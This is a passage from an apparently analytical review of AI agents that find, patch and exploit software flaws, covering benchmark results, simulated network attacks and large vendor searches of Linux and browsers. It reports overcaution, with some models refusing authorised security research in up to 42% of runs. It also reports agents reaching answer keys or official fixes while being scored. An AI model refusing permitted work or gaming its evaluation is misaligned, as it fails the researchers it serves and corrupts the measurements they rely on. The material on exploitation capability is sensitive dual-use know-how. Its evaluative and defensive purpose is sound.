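Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two general coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, using the same three models and up to five hours per task. On PatchEval, a set of 230 repairs for which agents receive only a written description of the flaw, EviRepair averaged 79.1%, OpenCode 71.9% and Codex 70.0%. On the 300 tasks of SEC-bench, which also supply crash information, the averages were 93.1%, 83.3% and 62.6%. The "average improvements" of 16.37% and 40.33% in the abstract are the sums of EviRepair's leads over the other two agents.

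To see what each stage contributed, they replaced its team of agents with a single agent and ran PatchEval again with GLM-5.2:

| Version | Tasks repaired, of 230 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full EviRepair | 168 | |
| One agent does the diagnosis | 159 | 9 |
| One agent does the patching | 156 | 12 |
| One agent does everything | 140 | 28 |

Replacing both teams reduced performance by more than the two separate losses combined. Shi and colleagues infer that each stage can catch mistakes the other misses. That is plausible, but each replacement removed both a reviewer and the division of labour, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The single-agent result is also identical to OpenCode's with GLM-5.2 in each of the three programming languages, so it probably comes from OpenCode itself, whose harness may differ from EviRepair's in other ways. The additional agents also make more model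 calls, which may account for some of the gain.

The pattern of results fits the idea that the gains come from evidence. EviRepair's lead on SEC-bench was largest where the agents had to work out the cause from a report and smaller where crash information already pointed to the faulty code. It had no advantage on flaws that let an attacker make a server send network requests. The test machines had no network access, so the agents probably could not check whether such a flaw remained. EviRepair also failed every task whose real fix changed four or more files, perhaps because its description of a flaw centres on a single cause.

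### Do better models make harnesses unnecessary?

In 2025, Heelan, an experienced vulnerability researcher, reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that OpenAI's o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel without using any tools. This was an early case for doing without a harness, but Heelan did much of a harness's work by hand. He selected the code, told the model what kind of flaw to look for, ran each request 100 times and sorted through the reports.

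In 8 of 100 runs on about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found a flaw that Heelan already knew about. On about 12,000 lines it found that flaw only once, but the output of another run contained the new flaw. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. The experiment showed that a bare model could do the reasoning, but a person still had to direct it and check the results.

Newer comparisons provide stronger evidence against elaborate harnesses. Long instructions helped GPT-5.5 only a little, and a map of the code gave it no clear benefit. On PatchEval, EviRepair beat the better of its two rivals by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest model, but by only 1.3 with DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, the strongest. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found no harness that led consistently across seven models. On its larger set of tasks, it ruled out a difference of more than five points in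 eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

The trend in EviRepair is less regular than its PatchEval results suggest. On SEC-bench, its lead was 6.3 points with the smallest model and with the strongest, but 16.7 points with GLM-5.2. Qwen3.8-27B also beat GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks when both models ran in OpenCode, so smaller models are not always weaker.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. For the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 6.6 points, but only 3.3 without its worst harness. These results are compatible with those of *What Does a Harness Buy?*. A capable model does about equally well in most competent harnesses, but a poorly matched harness can still greatly lower a smaller model's score.

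Stronger models can also keep gaining from better instructions. In experiments by Ullah and colleagues, GPT-5.4 improved by 18.5 points and GPT-5.4-mini by 17. A stronger model may also need different guidance, even if it needs less of it. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite a report from the security company XBOW that it had to rewrite its prompts for a newer Claude model to get the model's full benefit.

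A harness that simply runs several models several times and merges the results would also find flaws that any single run misses. The 24 pairings that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested found 265 distinct security flaws. The best pairing found 160 of these in two runs, and 38 turned up with only one model. Depending on the model, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs.

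The argument against harnesses is most convincing for detailed guidance on how to search, which a strong model often does not need. It is much weaker for the parts that combine several searches, keep a patch's reviewer separate from its writer, or run tests, whose results a model cannot get through better reasoning alone.

### How agents fail to adapt

Feedback helps only if the agent responds to it sensibly. Some agents repeat failed actions, a problem *ReAct* recorded in 2022. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on harnesses for small models, describes a detector in the coding agent OpenHands that counts repeated patterns of actions and results. Such a detector can show that an agent is stuck, but the agent still has to find something else to try.

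Agents also misread what they find. Ullah and colleagues describe a task in which the agent found a test that the program's developers had written for related behaviour, and submitted a near copy of it as a proof of vulnerability. The agent had found the right area of the code but wrongly assumed that something resembling a known test would trigger the flaw. Agents can also misread test results, because a script may finish without an error either when the flaw is gone or when the script has successfully demonstrated it. Shi and colleagues instruct EviRepair's reviewer to look for this confusion.

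Agents sometimes hardly use the feedback available to them. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a tool for asking questions about the call graph. Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches of files in each of two runs. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch but confirmed only 77.5 flaws per run, compared with 91.0 when it received a fuller map at the start.

Stopping too early is another common failure. *AutoLab* (2026) found that models working on long engineering tasks tended to submit prematurely in a harness designed for making patches, so the researchers had to add instructions that encouraged persistence. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured the effect of a check that an agent must pass before it can finish. Without the check, a 4-billion-parameter model delivered a result on 73% of new tasks, down from 88%. Removing the check made no clear difference to a 9-billion-parameter model's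 score on development tasks.

An agent can also learn the wrong lessons from a series of attempts. When Ullah and colleagues had their system revise its instructions without filtering the advice, it looked only at failed tasks in 13 of 14 rounds. In 57% of rounds it adopted at least one change that contradicted something that had worked. When two pieces of advice conflicted, it adopted both in 78% of cases, and the instructions grew from 122 words to 2,612. Requiring each piece of advice to have support from several tasks reduced the noise, but the system still added duplicates and its performance later declined. It kept improving for longer when it also checked whether the instructions already covered a point, and reworded the existing advice if they did.

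## Benchmarks that test agents on both attack and repair

Controlled comparisons show what a harness adds to one job, such as finding flaws or fixing them. To learn whether agents are better at attack or at repair, researchers have to give both jobs to the same agents on the same software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, did this with 25 real open-source systems and 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is the basis of three tasks:

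- **Detect.** The agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, but no information about the flaw. It must write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on a version in which the researchers have patched a known flaw. An exploit that breaks one of the system's health checks also counts.
- **Exploit.** The agent gets the original bounty report and must carry out a specified attack.
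- **Patch.** The agent gets details of the flaw and must change the code so that the researchers' own exploit fails, while the system's tests and health checks still pass.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three were commercial coding agents, and the other five ran in a plain harness that the researchers wrote, in which the model types shell commands.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Value detected | Value patched |
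|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1,350 | $13,862 |
| Codex (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| Codex (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $2,400 | $14,422 |
| Plain harness (o3) | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $0 | $3,216 |
| Plain harness (GPT-4.1) | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $0 | $4,420 |
| Plain harness (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $1,080 | $3,832 |
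| Plain harness (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| Plain harness (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $125 | $4,318 |

These scores are dated, since all the models are from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The three coding agents were much better at repair than at exploitation, but much of that gap came from the harness, so it does not by itself show that AI favoured defenders. Running in Codex, o3 patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. In the plain harness, it patched only 35% and exploited 37.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also patched more flaws in the coding agent than in the plain harness, but it exploited fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with patches and may only complicate an exploit.

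The low detection rates are harder to dismiss. In early 2025, finding the flaw was the hard part for both attackers and defenders. The best agent found 5 of the 40 flaws unaided, whereas agents given the bounty report exploited between 13 and 27. When the researchers named the general type of flaw, the total value of the flaws that the eight agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

The paper's figure of $69,508 for repairs is the sum over all eight agents, so it can count the same repair up to eight times. The dollar values are also based on bounties, which reflect the value of finding and fixing a flaw but not the damage an exploit could do, so the totals cannot be used to compare attack with defence.

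### The same three tasks with money at stake

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) applied the three tasks to smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built the benchmark from 117 flaws in 40 audits, most of them from public contests to find flaws. To pass an exploit task, an agent has to drain funds from contracts on a private test blockchain.

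The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% on exploiting vulnerabilities and 41.5% on patching them. GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 33.3% on exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, at 45.6%.

The reversal owes more to the design of the tasks than to any change in the agents. BountyBench gives a patching agent details of the flaw, but in EVMbench the agent has to find it first. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws when OpenAI's team told it which mechanism was broken. EVMbench's exploit tasks also cover a smaller, selected set of 24 flaws. OpenAI adds that exploit agents have an explicit goal, draining funds, and can keep trying until they succeed, whereas detection agents sometimes stop after finding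 a single flaw.

Peng and colleagues reran detection with 26 combinations of model, harness and settings, and exploitation with 15. Their best detection score, 47.5%, was nearly the same as the original best. Their best exploit score was only 61.1%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached at most 49.7%, more than 20 points below its original result. They ran most combinations only once, so some of the difference is probably chance, but scores that vary this much between two teams cannot reliably rank models that perform similarly.

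The answer key also has problems. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found at least four entries labelled high severity that are not exploitable in practice. The detection score counts only flaws that human auditors reported, so an agent gets no credit for finding a new one and no penalty for a false alarm. The score therefore ignores precision, which matters a great deal to the people who receive reports.

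### Reproducing and exploiting known flaws

Benchmarks with a single kind of task can be much larger. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives a general description of a flaw and must produce a proof of vulnerability. According to a web page of notes also called *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 51% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 67%. The newest score there is 83%, by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in spring 2026.

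*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability, and asks for a working exploit within two hours. The benchmark has 898 cases: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each target holds a secret value that the agent can read only by running unauthorized code. A second agent then checks the record of the attempt, in case the first succeeded through an easier flaw.

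| Model | Solved, of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Average minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118 |

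The best result was 157 successes, or 17% of the cases, with the targets' standard defences switched off. Switching them on cut success substantially, though not to zero. The cases from ordinary programs come mainly from CyberGym's collection, so the two benchmarks can be roughly compared. Mythos Preview could reproduce 83% of CyberGym's flaws but exploited only 21% of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym, even when given the proof. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since some flaws may let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more. Even so, a high score for reproducing flaws is a poor guide to a model's skill at exploiting them.

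Developers often take part in such tests. Anthropic collaborated on the ExploitGym runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. For ExploitBench, a related benchmark, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

### Repair scores and a test for unknown flaws

On the repair side, PatchEval's scores have risen quickly, partly because its maintainers replaced the tests. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 flaws with CVE records in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, and provides runnable tests for 230 of them. In November 2025 the best system repaired 53 of the 230, or 23%. In July 2026 the maintainers released *PatchEval-Verified* (2026), with new tests for the same 230 flaws, because some of the old tests were so closely fitted to one repair that they rejected others that were just as good. On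 the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex repairs 193, or 84%, and GPT-5.4 repairs 181.

The rise from 53 to 193 reflects both better agents and different tests, and only a rerun of the 2025 systems on the new tests could separate the two effects. The new tests are so strict in places that some official fixes may fail them. The old tests had gaps. *ExploreRepair* (2026), a paper on another repair system, lists 176 of the 230 cases as having both a security test and unit tests. Results differ slightly even for the same model and harness. *PatchEval-Verified* lists 154 repairs for GLM-5.2 in OpenCode, compared with 140 in the experiments with EviRepair.

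Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a more recent leaderboard, covers finding and patching flaws together. On 5 November 2026, Meta's Wonder led with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. The score is useful for choosing a model but doesn't show whether the model is better at finding flaws or at fixing them.

All these benchmarks depend on flaws that were already known. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit for 13 Android apps by using 495 probes, small programs that check whether one of an app's security rules still holds after an attack. A probe might check, for instance, that an account cannot read files it does not own. Because a probe tests the rule rather than a particular flaw, it can detect an attack through a flaw that nobody had discovered when the researchers wrote the probe.

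The benchmark, from September 2026, gave each of five agents two attempts. When agents had only the compiled and deliberately obscured version of each app, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode did best, breaking a rule in 7 of 13 apps when attacking from a malicious app on the same phone and in 2 of 12 when attacking from a remote account with few privileges. Access to source code raised the success rate across all agents only from 28.8% to 32.8%. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, 12 of which maintainers have validated.

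General-purpose probes for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records also ran during the malicious-app attacks, but they caught none of the 80 that succeeded. A benchmark that relied on such probes would have given every agent a score of zero on these attacks.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network without help. Attacking its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts when first tested, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No model had completed the attack before. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

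In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance. Stronger evidence is that the newer version completed a network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the early version was an internal checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some published comparisons used the early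 version, so two scores for "Mythos Preview" may come from quite different models.

### One flaw, two patches

An exploit for a given flaw either works or does not, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example.

The programming language PHP has a function, range, that lists the values between two endpoints. In one old version, certain combinations of endpoint types crashed it. The developers corrected the rule the function uses to tell those types apart. Another plausible patch adds a check just before the crash and returns an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass every test that existed before the fix. But the second patch breaks valid PHP programs that give one endpoint as a number and the other as a number in quotation marks, and only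 a test that the developers added with their fix reveals this.

Le and colleagues assembled 112 bugs whose developers had added such tests. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the same model could exploit 75% of these bugs. It would be better at repair than at attack if its patches were judged by the crash alone, but worse if they were judged by the developers' tests.

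The developers' tests can also fail a sound patch because it differs from the official one, a fault that PatchEval's maintainers had to correct. *CWE-bench* (2026), another repair benchmark, describes a search for tests that accepted bad patches or rejected good ones. Panels of AI judges inspected patches, and the researchers then reviewed by hand the cases in which judges and tests disagreed. After some of these reviews, they added checks for incomplete repairs; after others, they removed checks that assumed the official patch's structure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) lists four things that a repair score can mean: passing selected tests, passing a broader set of the project's tests, matching a reference program on generated inputs, or satisfying a human judge.

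### Contamination

Most benchmarks use public flaws because the official fix provides a reference answer, but a model may have read that fix during training. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents' patches on SEC-bench's repair tasks resembled the developers' own. The measure ignores comments and message wording, and compares the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. About 25% of the agents' patches were close enough to count as memorised.

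That figure may be too high. When the same models were given just the faulty code, without an agent's tools, they produced near copies only 11% of the time. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context available to an agent helps it recall more of the memorised fix. But an agent that understands the code better would also be more likely to arrive at the developers' solution independently, particularly when the natural fix is a single length check. Similarity alone is not enough to show which explanation is right. For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit.

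An agent can also come across the answer while it works. Le and colleagues saw one agent search the web, open the official fix and cite its URL in its report. Another looked through the project's history for an earlier repair of the same fault, as a good developer would, and found a change that contained the answer. A third was told to consult a folder of build and test scripts and found the official fix there, because the researchers had stored the scoring program's files in the same folder. Such mistakes in file permissions affected about 5% of cases in a full run. Each *PatchEval-Verified* container also includes a file based on the original fix, which whoever runs the benchmark must keep away from the agent.

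### Prepared targets

Like the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, benchmark designers get a flawed program running before the agent starts, and they often supply instructions for building and testing it. Le and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without those instructions. In C and C++ projects, which have no standard way of building a program, the instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust projects, which follow common conventions.

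The effect also depended on the form of the proof. A proof written as a readable Go program raised the crash-stopping rate from 69% to 95%, probably because it shows which function is at fault. A raw input file did not improve the rate in the C and C++ cases.

Peng and colleagues did the least preparation for the agents. They collected 22 real smart-contract thefts that happened after every tested model's release, and gave five agents six hours on each. Each agent had a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft and had to work out a profitable attack without hints. None of the 110 attempts succeeded.

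Memorisation is probably not the main reason for this result. In the detection tests on the same thefts, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases, a higher rate than on EVMbench's older and possibly familiar material. The agents failed mostly because they did not understand how several contracts interacted, or because they gave up after a run of failed transactions. The result shows that an agent could score 60% or 70% on selected exploit tasks and still fail every live one, but it dates from early 2026 and is weak evidence about current models.

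### Attempts, time and money

BountyBench allows three attempts, MobileCybench two, and the CyberGym scores above come from one. The difference can be large. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, a model that completes a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts would have a 66% chance of completing it at least once in three. Extra attempts help an intruder more than a developer, because the intruder needs only one success, while the developer still has to work out which of three different patches, if any, is right.

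Larger budgets do not help on every test. On AISI's corporate network, the newest models' progress climbs steeply past a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But in PatchBench, raising the limit from the usual $5 per task to as much as $25 barely improved the results, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

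ExploitGym's two-hour limit probably held back some models but not others. GLM-5.1 averaged 118 minutes per case, so it was nearly always still working when time ran out. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes and solved half as many cases as its predecessor, which suggests it stopped early for some other reason.

### Refusals

A model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 4.8 refused at some point in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, although Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. The other three agents never refused. Of the 66 runs with a refusal, 51 ended because of it, but 11 of the 66 still broke a security rule because the agent had already saved an exploit or continued after refusing.

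These refusals make the ranking of the top models less reliable. In the malicious-app attacks without source code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 7 apps and Opus 5 against 6, but Opus 5 refused in 46% of its runs. The scores fairly reflect what each product will do for an approved researcher, but they may badly understate what Opus 5 could do if it didn't refuse. ExploitGym ran its main experiments with safeguards off for this reason.

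How often a model refuses also depends on the harness. In BountyBench, o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex, whose built-in instructions told the model to be safe, and 0.37% of the time in the plain harness, whose prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. Refusals may therefore have lowered Codex's exploit scores and exaggerated the lead of repair over attack.

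## Tests on real software: unknown flaws and exploits built from patches

An agent that finds a previously unreported flaw cannot be relying on memory of that flaw, as it may be when it fixes an old one from a benchmark. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for testing Anthropic's models on software in daily use, and add that the owners can then repair whatever the agents find. However, there is no complete list of the flaws in such software, so nobody can count how many an agent missed.

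### From one flaw to hundreds

In an early result published in November 2024, Google said its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in phones, browsers and many other products. The developers had fixed the flaw the day Google reported it to them, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers had given Big Sleep recent changes to the code and asked it to look for flaws similar to ones already fixed. They later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. An agent can evidently find something that fuzzing misses, but one success is little evidence of how many false alarms an agent raises.

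XBOW's results from June 2025 give a better idea of precision. The company's agent reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and often pay for valid reports. The companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. That share includes 208 duplicates, which described real flaws that someone else had reported first. The other 433, or 49% of the closed reports, described genuine flaws that were new to the company. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the agent alone was probably less precise than the 72% suggests. This is still good evidence because the owners of the systems judged the reports, rather than XBOW.

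By early 2026, agents were doing much better on one class of flaw. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox from their tests of this model were real. Many real bugs don't affect security, which may explain why the count of vulnerabilities is so much lower.

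The perfect score is largely due to the kind of flaw involved. Anthropic mainly searches for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A standard testing tool reliably detects these errors once the agent triggers them. It does not detect logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because the program does nothing that the tool can detect as abnormal. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate reports of logic flaws nearly as well.

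Anthropic took the same approach much further with Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, and a simple harness. Each agent worked on an isolated copy of a program, started from a different source file and could run the program to test for suspected flaws. The harness began with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final agent discarded reports of bugs that were real but trivial. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and every major browser, and Anthropic had thousands of findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

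A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure.

Outside contractors who read 198 reports by hand agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and differed by more than one level in only 2%. Anthropic later reported a larger outside check, which confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings. That is about the 90% that Lbath and colleagues accept as expert precision when no expert rate exists. However, reviewers see only findings that have passed both the final agent and Anthropic's own triage, so the 90.6% measures the whole process, and the model's first suspicions must be wrong more often.

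### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a far larger search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. A single run confirmed 948 distinct flaws and drafted patches for them. It cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. All 948 flaws allow privilege escalation, which means someone with an ordinary account on a machine can take full control of it. An intruder without an account would first need another way in.

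In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) explains that the harness divided the work among several kinds of agent. Scout agents chose which parts of the code to audit, and analyst agents searched those parts for suspicious logic. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on a virtual machine, and exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks. The agents reproduced 1,724 flaws and exploited 55% of them. People reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

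Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, notes that people were publicly discussing a third of these flaws. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 were not under public discussion, still far more than any earlier search of the kernel had produced.

Results on the kernel also give a rough measure of progress. In 2025, Heelan's experiment with o3 found one unknown flaw in the kernel, along with many false positives. By June 2026, OpenAI's security programme had produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits for the kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026), and by November the number was 948. The effort behind these three figures differs too much to calculate a growth rate from them.

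Comparing models in the same harness is more informative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, exploited 948. Better models therefore account for a nearly sixfold increase. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, compared with the 14 that Opus 4.6 found in two weeks in early 2026.

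### Finding and exploiting as separate skills

In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. One month later it announced Mythos Preview, for which this was much less true. The clearest evidence is a test on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Mozilla had already patched them all. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

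The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw. The attempts targeted only the engine, so a success did not mean taking over the whole browser. But both models started with the same flaws, all of which Opus 4.6 had found by itself, so a better ability to find flaws cannot explain the difference in their results.

Another Anthropic test measures both skills together. The company runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and grades the worst crash each run causes from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 at least 150 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, and reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

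The two skills can improve at different rates partly because exploitation usually takes more steps. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, distinguish turning a flaw into a building block for an attack from combining such blocks into a complete attack. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory, and one such action is nearly useless against the several layers of defence in a modern operating system. Mythos Preview had to combine two to four flaws in nearly a dozen of its Linux exploits.

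A moderate improvement in a model could look like a sudden jump in its exploitation score, because every step of an exploit must succeed. If an exploit takes *n* steps and the agent completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole exploit with probability *p*^*n*. For a five-step exploit, raising *p* from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success from about 3% to 59%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a near-zero exploitation score is a poor guide to how the next model will do.

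Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. They attribute its gains in exploitation to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at writing patches. If they are right, a developer cannot easily build a much better repair agent without also building a better attacker. The developer can still restrict who uses the model and for what.

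Agents still find flaws more easily than they exploit them. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. It also found a serious flaw in software that separates a cloud provider's customers from one another, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Seven months later, GPT-6 Cyber still failed to exploit 45% of the kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents had reproduced. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, where the best model in May had solved 17% of the cases.

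Agents' growing skill at exploitation helps defenders in one respect, because a working exploit shows how serious a flaw is. OpenAI's tests showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than earlier reports had suggested. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that they might have dismissed as unexploitable from reading the code. Mythos Preview found the flaw and, without human help after the initial request, built a working exploit, which showed that the usual defences did not apply. An independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

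It also lets people without security training exploit flaws, which until recently usually required years of training or a skilled accomplice. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let them run their own code on another machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

### What the searches leave out

OpenAI's comparison of two models is rare evidence of how much a search for flaws can miss. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws. If both models examined the same code, GPT-6 Cyber exploited at least 782 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol either did not find or could not build an attack for. Repairing only the 166 would then have left hundreds of exploitable flaws in the kernel. Nobody knows how many flaws GPT-6 Cyber missed.

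Linux, Firefox and OpenBSD are among the most closely examined programs in the world, and researchers choose them partly because the easy flaws are long gone. An agent that succeeds there would probably find flaws faster in a small company's booking system, which no expert may ever have reviewed. How much faster is unknown, because such software often has few users and no published code, so researchers seldom test it. Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and Anthropic's researchers used this ability to find flaws in commercial browsers and operating systems.

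Most of these tests also took place on isolated copies of the software. For the unknown flaws, Carlini and colleagues kept all of each system's technical defences on, which makes the exploits more convincing than many benchmark results. But no security team was watching, and a failed attempt costs a researcher only a few dollars. In a real intrusion, staff may notice unusual activity, disconnect the machine and change the passwords, so a failed attempt could end the whole operation.

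XBOW came closest to real conditions because its agent probed other companies' live systems. But those companies had invited the testing and had no reason to block the agent. The results show that agents can find real flaws in working systems, but not how often they would get past defenders trying to stop them.

### Turning patches into exploits

An attacker can also start from a published patch instead of an unknown flaw. Building an exploit from a patch used to take rare expertise, and two groups of researchers have tested whether AI agents can now do it.

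Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June 2026, reports trials on recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel. The Windows trial is harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model has to work from the compiled program. An earlier trial by Carlini and colleagues used older Linux flaws, so the model may have remembered something about them. The researchers considered this unlikely because the exploits were no more sophisticated than those the model wrote for unknown flaws.

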